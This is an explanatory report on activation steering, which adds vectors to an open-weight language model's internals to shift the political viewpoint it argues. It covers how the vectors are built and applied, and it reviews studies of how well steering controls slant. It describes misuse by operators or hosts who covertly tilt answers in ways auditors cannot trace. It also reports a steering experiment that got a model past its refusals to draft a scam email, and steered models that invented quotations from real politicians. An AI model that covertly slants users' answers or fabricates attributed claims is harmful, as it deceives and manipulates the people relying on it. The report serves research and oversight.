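# Steering the viewpoint of open-weight language models at inference time, and its potential for cheap tailored persuasion

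## What viewpoint steering is and how it could be misused

Viewpoint steering changes the position a language model argues by altering the numbers the model computes as it writes. The person running the model adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these computations at each step, without retraining the model or rewording the question. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so it matters most for open-weight models (such as Meta's Llama family), whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run.

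Researchers developed steering mainly to understand language models and correct their behavior. But someone could misuse it for persuasion by making a model argue for a chosen side and adapt its arguments to each reader, cheaply and without anyone noticing.

### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. After an opening such as "Regarding immigration, I believe that", many continuations are plausible, and a model with a political slant tends to give higher probabilities to those that fit the slant.

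The model computes these probabilities from two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. It learns the weights in training, and they stay fixed while it writes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, has about eight billion weights. The model computes the activations anew for each piece of text it processes.

Activations move through the model along what researchers call the residual stream. Each token enters as a vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer uses the vector to compute an adjustment, then adds it to the vector. Part of the adjustment comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The vector that leaves the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Because each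 layer adds to the same vector, a change made halfway through the layers affects everything the later ones compute.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the internal state as a vector, a long list of numbers in which each concept is spread across many entries and each entry contributes to many concepts. No single entry therefore represents "conservative" or "in favor of gun control". A concept can still correspond to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. Viewpoint steering depends on political positions having such directions.

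### What prompting, fine-tuning and steering change

Prompting changes the text the model reads. Asking a model for an essay against a carbon tax, for example, is prompted advocacy. Several studies of persuasion call this "steering" even though it doesn't edit the model's activations. Companies that host chatbots also use prompting when they place standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation.

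Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model further, for example on thousands of partisan articles, until it favors their viewpoint without being instructed to. Restoring the old behavior means loading the old weights.

Steering changes the model's activations without changing its prompt or weights. As the model writes, the operator multiplies the steering vector by a number, the steering strength α, and adds the result to the activations. A larger α strengthens the effect, a negative α steers in the opposite direction, and an α of zero leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

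In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love" and used the difference as a steering vector. The unsteered model continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued them with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

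The best-known public example is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. In May 2024, the company amplified an internal pattern that becomes active when the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned, and let people talk to the altered model for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it.

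The idea predates both demonstrations, and Turner and colleagues trace it to a 2020 system, the Plug and Play Language Model, which used a separate classifier to nudge activations toward a wanted attribute. In 2022 other researchers found steering vectors inside an unmodified model, but each new vector needed its own optimization run. Activation addition, the 2023 method of Turner and colleagues, avoided that step by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. Around the same time, a separate group used a similar technique, inference-time intervention, to make answers more truthful. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, later found a liberal–conservative direction in three open models and steered along it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, located a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B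 using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Turner and colleagues expected steering to be more reliable than prompting, but Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report that it often does worse.

### Who can steer a model

Whoever runs a model's weights can steer it, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model. Tam chose Llama 3.1 8B because its open weights give full access to the activations, and ran every experiment on a single data-center GPU.

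Any company that hosts a model for others can also steer it, whether the model is open or closed. Anthropic could steer Golden Gate Claude, a closed model, because Anthropic ran it. People who use a closed model through its ordinary interface only send and receive text, so they cannot reach the activations. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers strengthened a pattern associated with scam emails, and Claude drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. Anthropic notes that users of its models cannot manipulate them in this way.

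### Ordinary uses

Most published work on steering has aims that few people would object to. One is to present several perspectives where a single averaged answer would hide disagreement, which researchers call pluralistic alignment. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a pool of 31 values, including tradition, fairness, karma and individualism. For each question, it selects the six most relevant values, steers a model toward each in a separate answer, and has another model combine the answers. Only the steered model needs open weights. On a set of health dilemmas, with Llama 2 7B combining the answers, the final answers covered 36% of the relevant values, against 23% for a system that prompts a model to adopt different personas. The persona system did better when either of two Qwen models combined the answers.

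The measurements that locate a political direction can also be used to audit a model by tracking slant token by token as it writes an essay. Kim and colleagues argue that this could catch biases that multiple-choice questionnaires miss. They also suggest using steering to simulate the opinions of different groups for research, with less computation than fine-tuning requires. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is a case study in using steering to reduce social biases.

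Pluralistic alignment and covert persuasion rely on the same operation. VISPA uses it to include several viewpoints in one answer, while a propagandist would apply a single vector without disclosing it.

### Two ways to misuse it

In their ethics statement, Kim and colleagues warn that "malicious actors or AI product providers" might deliver deliberately biased output and bypass public discussion of fairness and transparency. These two kinds of potential misuser differ enough to need separate treatment.

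In the operator case, a person or organization runs an open-weight model privately and uses it to produce slanted posts, articles or conversations. The readers don't know that a model wrote the text, or don't know who is behind it. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* describes CopyCop, a Russian network that generates its content with self-hosted, "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, which lack the usual refusals, instead of Western AI services. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) reports that the network includes more than 300 fake news websites. There is no reported sign that it uses activation steering. CopyCop therefore shows that such operators have the access that steering requires, and that they can run a large campaign without steering.

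In the host case, people knowingly consult an AI assistant, for homework, shopping or news, and the company that runs it has tilted the answers without telling them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes how this could work. Two answers to a question about regulation can be equally accurate, though one emphasizes consumer protection and accountability and the other emphasizes compliance costs and lost flexibility. A host could make one framing more likely without inventing facts or ruling the other out, so a user who asked again might still get the other answer and suspect nothing. The host could also adjust how strongly it favors a framing for each user, depending on how receptive that user seems.

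Camargo also explains why outsiders would struggle to trace such a slant to its source. Suppose a company wants its assistant to produce tokens with certain probabilities, using only tokens that the original model could already produce. The company can get exactly those probabilities by adjusting the model's final output scores. A differently trained model could produce the same probabilities without any adjustment, so an observer cannot tell from the text alone which of the two is running. The proof covers only adjustments to the output scores, but Camargo argues that the conclusion also applies to activation steering. A single steering vector could not reproduce every possible pattern, but it still seems right that an observer who sees only a slanted answer cannot tell whether it came from steering, training or a hidden prompt. Auditors are better placed if they have the weights or a reference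 copy of the model to compare. Camargo presents slanting by the company that hosts a model as technically feasible and offers no evidence that any major provider does it.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a precedent for shifting a model's viewpoint with prompts. In July 2025 users complained that its answers had moved to the right. Fortune (2025) reported that the shift came after xAI changed the system prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* recounts how the newspaper later tested this by applying old system prompts to Grok and asking each version 41 political questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11 the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had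 moved left, mostly on social issues.

Even with full control of its system, the host got a much less uniform shift than one would expect from a deliberate push to the right. The reporters could reconstruct earlier versions because they had the text of the old prompts. A steering vector adds nothing to the text the model reads, so if the host had used one, there would have been no wording to extract or leak.

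Regulators have begun to address steering by hosts. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement warning that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The passages quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) apply to altering or steering outputs in general, and they treat even changes made to comply with state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, as possible deception. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. A rule against slanted answers does require someone to decide what an unslanted answer looks like. A rule that only required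 hosts to disclose their interventions would avoid much of this difficulty.

### What would have to be true

The worry about cheap, tailored persuasion through steering combines several claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

1. The control works. Adding a vector moves the model to the intended position, by roughly the intended amount, and the text stays readable.
2. Steering adds something to a prompt. An operator can already ask an open-weight model to argue a side.
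3. The resulting text changes what people think.
4. Tailoring helps, so that arguments adapted to each reader do better than one good argument sent to everybody.
5. The text reaches people cheaply, counting the cost of getting it in front of them as well as the cost of generating it.
6. Readers, platforms and auditors fail to detect it.
7. Safeguards in the weights, such as refusal training or resistance to tampering, fail to stop it.

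The evidence on each claim follows in that order, but the claims matter in different ways. If AI-written text persuades nobody, the other claims hardly matter. If steering adds nothing to a prompt, AI persuasion may be just as dangerous, but steering isn't the cause and restricting it would achieve little. Mass persuasion would still be possible even if tailoring turned out to be useless.

The host case also depends on fewer of these claims than the operator case. A host already has an audience that comes to it with questions, so reaching people costs almost nothing extra. Safeguards in the weights do little to stop a company that controls those weights. Detecting the steering means auditing a known service. That service has a reputation to lose, and its customers notice when the answers change, as Grok's users did.

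## How a viewpoint vector is built and applied

To build a viewpoint vector, a researcher runs texts from two opposing sides through a model and records the activations. The researcher then finds a direction that separates the two sets, and adds that direction to the activations when the model writes something new. The published methods differ mainly in how they find the direction.

### Recording the two sides

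The two sets of text should differ in viewpoint and in as little else as possible. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes a common setup in which both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with opposite answers. The shared topic and wording largely cancel when the researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other.

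A language model can also write the examples. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) had a model write 500 responses showing a trait and 500 showing its opposite, then averaged the activations over the tokens of each response. They also tried replacing the opposite set with text that the model produced from an empty prompt. But a political vector built that way would also capture whatever distinguishes political text from other text, so vectors for two rival positions would share a component.

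Kim and colleagues asked each model to generate a statement by one of 552 US politicians in office between 2019 and 2021, and recorded the activations just before the statement began. Their vector therefore captures how the model represents those politicians. They used nothing the politicians had written, whereas Tam started from tweets by members of Congress.

### The difference of means

The simplest recipe averages the activations on each side, at one chosen layer, and subtracts:

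v = mean(A) − mean(B)

Here A and B are the activations from the two sides, and v is the steering vector. While the model writes, the operator replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

and the later layers work from h′. A positive α moves the text toward side A.

Im and Li proved that the difference of means is the best single vector for moving every activation from side B toward its partner from side A, in that it leaves the smallest average squared error. This holds for the same reason that the average is the best single guess at a list of numbers. The proof is about distances between activations and doesn't guarantee anything about the text. But in tests on a Llama chat model with seven billion parameters, the difference of means also beat three other methods on all seven behaviors they tried, none of which was political. With a vector for refusing requests, for example,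 the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time, against 80% for the next-best method.

Tam's results on partisanship look less favorable to the difference of means. At the layer she chose in Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 72% of the time, compared with about 95% for a direction fitted to tell the parties apart. Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. However, the fitted direction is also a single direction, so a simpler explanation is that tweets vary in many ways besides party, and fitting can discount that variation better than subtracting averages, which doesn't account for it. The two studies also measured different things, since Tam tested how well a direction identifies partisanship and Im and Li tested how well it changes answers.

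Values of α are hard to compare across papers because the typical length of the activations varies by layer and model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

### A worked example

Real steering vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (2, 1) on side A and (0, 1) on side B. Subtracting B's average from A's gives v = (2, 0). The second entry is zero because the two averages are the same there.

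To choose the next word, the model compares its final activation with an output vector for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the word's score. The difference between two words' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them. Suppose the sentence so far is "The carbon tax is a", the candidates are "burden" and "safeguard", and the output vector for "burden" minus the one for "safeguard" is (0.5, 0.2). With α = 1, steering changes the log-odds by

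2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.0

An increase of 1.0 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the two words were equally likely before, "burden" now has a 73% chance. It would have 88% with α = 2 and 27% with α = −1.

The effect of a push on a word depends on how likely the word already was. A push that raises one word's probability from 10% to 23% raises a 1% word to only about 3%. A moderate push therefore matters most where the alternatives were about equally likely. The effect can also build up over an essay, because each word the model picks influences the next.

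The example treats the steering vector as if it went straight to the output, but in a real model the later layers also respond to it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues split the result into αv itself, which the residual stream carries through to the end, and a remainder, which covers everything the later layers do in response. The model then rescales the total before scoring the words. The remainder could strengthen or counteract the effect of αv, so researchers have to test a vector by generating text with it.

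### Fitting a probe

Kim and colleagues found their direction by training linear probes to predict the ideology score of each politician in their data from the activations of the model's attention heads. Political scientists calculate these scores, which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), from voting records. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so the researchers trained 1,024 probes, one per head.

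Each probe predicts the score y as θ·x, a weighted sum of the head's activations x. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients θ that minimize

Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large coefficients, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of these particular politicians.

The researchers fitted each probe on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. In Llama 2 7B, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. They then steered only the most predictive heads, between 16 and 96 of them, by changing each head's activations to

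x′ = x + ασθ

where σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations. Some heads vary much more than others, and this scaling lets a single α work for all of them.

To check whether the probes had only learned which politicians go with which scores, the researchers prompted the models to write as 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. For Llama 2 7B, the predictions correlated at 0.80 with analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had learned something more general than the scores of individual politicians.

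Tam fitted her probes to the residual stream, using tweets labeled by party. She objects that a voting score doesn't measure how partisans talk, which is what a language model has to reproduce. The news-outlet result partly addresses this objection, since outlets don't have voting records.

### Using a sparse autoencoder

With the first two recipes, the researcher chooses a contrast and then looks for its direction. A sparse autoencoder produces a large catalog of directions first, and the researcher picks from it. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few ingredients, called features. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the usual equations:

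f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The first line turns the activation h into a long list f of feature strengths. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training pushes most of the list to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation, as ĥ, from the features that remain. Each column of W₂ is the direction for one feature, and adding more of it to the activation steers the model toward that feature. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern that Anthropic amplified was one such feature.

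Tam trained autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. Five of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party were recognizable political themes. One responded to talk of voting rights and democracy, and the thirty tweets that activated it most were all Democratic. Another responded to attacks on the administration over issues such as immigration enforcement and the tax authority, and its top thirty tweets were all Republican. But another of the ten responded to heated rhetoric from both parties.

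Such features could allow narrower steering than a single left–right vector, for example toward one argument about immigration, but they take more work. In Tam's first attempts, more than 27,000 features were active on a typical activation, which was too many to be useful, so she had to change the design.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these recipes assume that a model represents a viewpoint as a direction. This assumption is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish several versions of the hypothesis in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

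The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, has clear counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some represent the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models like these. The weak version is that some concepts have linear directions. Many examples support it, but they don't show that the next concept, or the same concept in a new model, will have one.

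Viewpoint steering needs a direction that can change a concept as well as measure it. Lee and colleagues describe a causal version of the hypothesis that links measuring to changing, but note that its mathematical proofs apply only to a model's last layer. Steering usually targets much earlier layers, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

Kim and colleagues also trained small non-linear networks to predict the politicians' scores, and these did hardly any better than the linear probes. In Llama 2 7B, the best correlation was 0.855 for the non-linear networks and 0.854 for the linear probes, and in one of the other two models the linear probe did slightly better. This suggests that a linear model suits American politics fairly well, but they caution that a single left–right line may fit less polarized countries poorly.

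Whether researchers can find a clear direction also depends on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when identifying whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. Similarly, a model could have a clear direction for "conservative" without having one for "against this particular tax".

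### Why middle layers

Researchers usually add the vector somewhere in the middle of the model. Tam reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, probes could barely detect partisanship in the first few layers, and the signal became stable only around layer 14 of 32. It was strongest in the last layer, but a change made there leaves no later layers to turn it into a different argument. She chose layer 18 because the signal was already stable and many layers remained.

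When Kim and colleagues steered attention heads in layers 1 to 21 of Llama 2 7B, the correlation between the steering strength α and the slant of the resulting text was 0.54. In layers 22 to 32 it was about zero, even though probes could also predict political slant from heads there.

*Steering by Influence* (2026) suggests another reason to favor the middle layers, though it is still a hypothesis. The first layers interpret the incoming tokens and the last ones prepare the output, so steering at either end may disrupt the text more.

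The best layer also varies by concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that a vector can look unreliable only because researchers tested it at one fixed layer. Turner and colleagues found in an early experiment that a vector that made GPT-2 XL talk about weddings worked best at layer 6 of 48. Changing a model's topic may not require the later, more abstract stages of processing that changing its political position does.

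Testing every layer takes many runs, but the recordings can narrow the choice before any steering is done. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) measured how far apart the two sides were at each layer, relative to their spread. Across three models and several behaviors, steering at the layer with the widest separation typically achieved 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110. The results from Llama 2 7B show why layers chosen this way still need checking.

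### Why too strong a push breaks the text

Extending the worked example to three candidate words shows what goes wrong when α is large. Suppose a neutral word has a 90% chance, a mildly partisan one 9%, and an extreme one 1%. Each unit of α adds 0 to the neutral word's score, 1 to the mild word's and 2 to the extreme word's. At α = 2, the mild word's chance rises to 32%. At α = 5, it falls to 6%, and the extreme word's chance reaches 94%. Above that, the model would choose the extreme word almost every time, whether or not it fits the sentence.

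Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most words follow this rise and fall in a simplified model, and observed the same pattern in real ones. They also proved that when α is large enough, the steering vector outweighs everything else and the prompt no longer affects the output. At moderate values of α, the text shows the intended concept and the model still has a choice of words. This useful range varies with the prompt, so a strength that works for one question may be too high for another.

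Kim and colleagues reached this limit with all three of their models. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40% of each model's essays were coherent. At α = −50, an essay on abortion from Mistral 7B ended up repeating "or are not able to work" over and over.

A common explanation is that a model's normal activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats normal activations as lying near a surface and assumes that the model becomes less capable the further steering moves its activations from that surface. The later layers have only learned to process activations like those that occurred in training.

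In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, damage to the model's general ability to predict text grows with the square of the steering strength α when α is small, so halving α cuts the damage to about a quarter. Raj measured the trade-off between changing a model's behavior and losing accuracy on ordinary ability tests, using four models and seven nonpolitical behaviors. He chose the strongest setting that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy, then checked it on new questions. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit when it was one percentage point, compared with 73% when it was three.

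*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the steering strength for every token, setting it as high as possible while keeping the activation within the range typical of the target behavior. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) instead uses a second model to move the steered activations back toward normal ones.

### Steering as a shift in belief

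Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a more general account of what steering does. They treat a language model as if it were estimating which concept applies to the text in front of it, for example what kind of person is speaking. The model's "belief" in a concept is the probability it gives that concept, which the researchers infer from its answers. A prompt supplies evidence for or against the concept. Steering changes how likely the concept was before any evidence came in:

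log-odds of the concept = starting log-odds + evidence from the prompt + aα

The constant a depends on the model and the vector. The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example, but it applies to a whole concept instead of a pair of words. If a model takes the conservative side in 10% of its answers, steering that adds 2.2 to the log-odds raises that share to 50%, and another 2.2 raises it to 90%. The same addition changes the share most when it is near 50% and very little when it is near 0% or 100%.

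The effects of prompting and steering add together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A model whose prompt contains many examples of a persona needs less steering to adopt it, and an opposing prompt can cancel the steering. Near the point where the model switches, a small change in either one can flip most of its answers.

The researchers tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The personas included narcissism, psychopathy and moral nihilism. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt while varying the steering strength. Their formula, with four numbers fitted for each persona, predicted how often Llama 3.1 8B would answer in character, with a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. It did equally well on a 70-billion-parameter version of the model.

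The formula holds only over a limited range of α, beyond which the answers drift toward chance. In some models, including Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The tests also involved short answers about personality, and writing an essay that argues for a policy is a much less constrained task.

Steering also differs from a hidden prompt, even when it has the same effect on the answers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, almost certainly no prompt would produce a steered model's activations. This applies to both difference-of-means vectors and random ones. Even a vector designed to reproduce a real prompt's activations at one token fails to match them at the next.

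## How far steering controls the position a model argues

Steering can shift the average political slant of what a small open-weight model writes, and several research groups have shown this with different models and steering vectors. It is much less reliable at making a model argue a particular position every time. On some questions the text sounds more conservative or more liberal but reaches the same conclusion, and on others the vector shifts the answer in the opposite direction from the one intended.

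### Moving the average

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test on free text. They used the probes they had trained on 552 US lawmakers to steer three models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about seven billion parameters. They asked for a statement on each of nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change, and began the model's answer with "I believe that". They tried seven steering strengths and six numbers of attention heads, and collected one essay for every combination, 1,134 in total.

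GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rated the apparent ideology of each essay's writer on a seven-point scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. To check these ratings, ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of the essays. Their average ratings put the essays in nearly the same order as GPT-4o's did, with a correlation of 0.95. All 21 essays came from Llama 2, so the check did not cover GPT-4o's ratings of the other two models' essays.

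When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate that steering strength accounted for 37% of the variation in slant in Llama 2 and about 15% in the other two. These figures probably understate the control somewhat, because they pool nine issues and a model's usual slant may differ between issues. Even so, α is a weak predictor of how any single essay from Mistral or Vicuna will read.

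Steering worked best on immigration and abortion, and worst on free speech and trust in science, although the effect was in the intended direction on all nine issues. The researchers suspect that people hold a wider range of stances on immigration and abortion. Free speech may also be hard to rate, since both American parties claim to defend it.

The vectors changed length as well as slant on gun control and climate change, where essays steered to the left were much longer than essays steered to the right. Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended, a 2023 strike by American auto workers and a 2024 law on nuclear energy. So steering doesn't depend on the model having been trained on partisan commentary about the subject.

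### Slant without a change of position

The nuclear energy example also shows how a rating of slant can mislead. The law, the ADVANCE Act, supports the development of new reactors. When the researchers steered Llama 2 to the left, its output described the law as a step toward a more "equitable" future and mentioned marginalized communities. When they steered it to the right, the output cited lower licensing costs and a simpler licensing process as benefits. All three outputs, including the unsteered one, supported the law, so none would have helped someone who wanted to turn readers against it.

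The unsteered model's answer already favored same-sex marriage, and steering the model to the left barely changed it. Steering it to the right produced a statement that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, followed by a claim that marriage is between a man and a woman. A reader would notice the contradiction, but an ideology score doesn't measure whether an answer is consistent.

Tam's examples are shorter and more dramatic. Her fitted direction in Llama 3.1 8B ranked tweets from the two parties in the right order about 95% of the time. When she asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64% of the time. The figures measure different things, and many tweets have nothing partisan in them, but the gap suggests that the model's activations contain more partisan information than its answers show.

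She then steered the model's responses to 150 prompts on partisan subjects by adding a vector 15–30% as long as the activations. The table summarizes the five political examples she published.

| Prompt | Steered left | Steered right | Intended side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would… | give every American fairer, more effective coverage | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" | Both |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would… | bring long-term benefits for workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year | Both |
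| Repealing Obamacare would… | be a "reckless" move | raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions | Left only |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be… | a "grave threat" to democracy | "a power grab by Trump", though a larger court would be constitutional | Neither clearly |
| Bernie Sanders represents… | the progressive wing, as "a champion of the working class" | "the radical left", though he is a moderate in Vermont | Both, in tone |

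In the first two rows, steering reversed the model's conclusion on the same prompt. The Sanders row shows what Tam calls a shift of register, in which the vocabulary and emotional tone change to match one political camp.

She puts the Obamacare pair in that category too. Steered left, the model quoted a Democratic politician, and steered right, it cited medical charities, but both versions opposed repeal, so an operator who wanted an argument for repeal would have got one against it. The result in the Supreme Court row is worse. "Packing" the court means adding justices, an idea associated with Democrats, yet the left-steered text attacked it and the right-steered text ended up explaining why it would be legal.

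Tam describes the changes across her prompts as systematic and predictable, but she gives no success rate for all 150. Her five examples don't establish one, and if she chose them because they were striking, the actual rate could be lower than they suggest. The steering strength also differs between examples, from 15% for Medicare to 30% for Sanders, so a single setting might not reproduce all of them.

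A partisan vector can also affect answers to questions that aren't about politics. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the left-steered model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and the right-steered one listed Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Asked about the American Dream, the model mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered one way and a conservative radio show when steered the other. Its answers about which car to buy and how to power a home were much the same either way. A company that wanted to tilt its assistant only on tax policy would risk tilting its travel and culture answers as well, which would give users more chances to notice.

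The range of useful strengths can be narrow. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, it gave both sides. Steering it left at a strength of 1.5 made it challenge the idea. Steering it right at 1.5 produced a muddled answer that supported inheritance and then went off topic. At 2 it clearly endorsed the idea, and at 2.5 the text broke down into strings of "believe that support". This is a single example, and the main paper gives no success rate for free text.

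Steering to the right may be harder than steering to the left in these models. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 to rewrite 240 political statements in neutral language while steering it with the method of Kim and colleagues. The rewrites moved in the direction of the steering, and one that was steered left gained a phrase about "systemic oppression", but those steered right often became less coherent. One likely reason is that the models already lean left, so they need a larger push to reach a conservative position, and larger pushes damage the output more.

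### Invented quotations from real people

Of the side effects, Tam worries most about her steered model making up quotations. In the Medicare example, which used her weakest setting, the rightward text attributed the "nightmare" line to Mo Brooks, a former Republican congressman, along with a prediction of a 20–30% tax increase. In the Supreme Court example, the leftward text had Barack Obama condemn court expansion at an online fundraiser. She could find no source for these statements.

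Across the 150 prompts, the left-steered model attributed remarks to the public health figures Anthony Fauci and Rochelle Walensky and the former Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow, among others. The right-steered model did the same with the physicians Marc Siegel and Paul Offit. According to Tam, the model tended to choose real people whose politics matched the steering direction and to give them plausible things to say.

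It is less clear that steering caused the inventions. When Tam removed the partisan component from the activations instead of strengthening it, the model still produced a fake opinion column under the name of the law professor Jonathan Turley, with a date and time. Her printed examples include no completions from the unmodified model for comparison. Language models often invent sources without steering, especially when a prompt looks like the start of a news article. The safest reading is that the vector influences whose name appears, but the model already tended to invent quotations.

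Tam argues that readers find such attributed claims hard to verify and easy to believe. But the claims are also risky for propagandists. A journalist can ask Brooks whether he said it, and a company whose assistant invents quotations from politicians has a problem even if nobody suspects a political motive.

### What questionnaires show

Other researchers test steering with questionnaires, which are easier to score. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. The researchers gave the test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each request. Larger models scored further toward the libertarian left,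 and answers in English were among the most left-leaning.

That part of the study only measured the models. For the steering part, the researchers tested one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. They built difference-of-means vectors from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts and applied them to 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total. In English, the model's average position moved toward the target under all 11 wordings, and the model still gave usable answers.

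The same English vectors also moved the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model must represent political slant in a partly similar way across languages. But steering could make more answers unusable, and which direction did more damage depended on the language. In Turkish, steering to the left at a strength of 25 raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8, while the number stayed near zero with steering to the right. In Romanian, steering to the right at that strength raised it from 2.9 to 25.6, while steering to the left had little effect until the strength reached 30. When many answers are unusable, the compass position is based only on the rest, so it is weaker evidence of control.

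Steering can change a model's answers on individual policies without changing its overall political alignment. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion vectors and had them fill in the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. In Mistral 7B, positive emotions pushed answers on individual policies to the left and negative ones pushed them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. A party's rank depends on the whole set of answers, so a few changes can leave the order intact.

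Two other models hardly responded. Qwen 2.5 7B was locked into one answer on 89% of the policy statements, and Gemma 2 9B on 95%. These tests used emotion vectors, so a vector built from political text might still work on those models. A vector for two styles of moral reasoning, one based on duties and the other on consequences, changed Mistral 7B's moral judgments as intended but had no effect on either political test.

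Zhang's voting experiment supports the same conclusion with a political vector. The prompts asked three models whether a liberal or a conservative voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. For the liberal voter, all three kept choosing Biden at almost any steering strength. For the conservative voter, Llama 3.1 8B shifted as intended, Qwen 2.5 7B barely shifted, and Llama 2 chose Biden more often as Zhang steered it to the right. Yet the same kind of vector had shifted Llama 2's rewrites in the intended direction.

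Questionnaires and free text measure different effects of steering. A forced choice depends on the probabilities of a few short answers, so steering shows up only if it shifts their relative probabilities. In an essay, steering acts on every word, so it can slant the examples and tone even when the conclusion stays the same.

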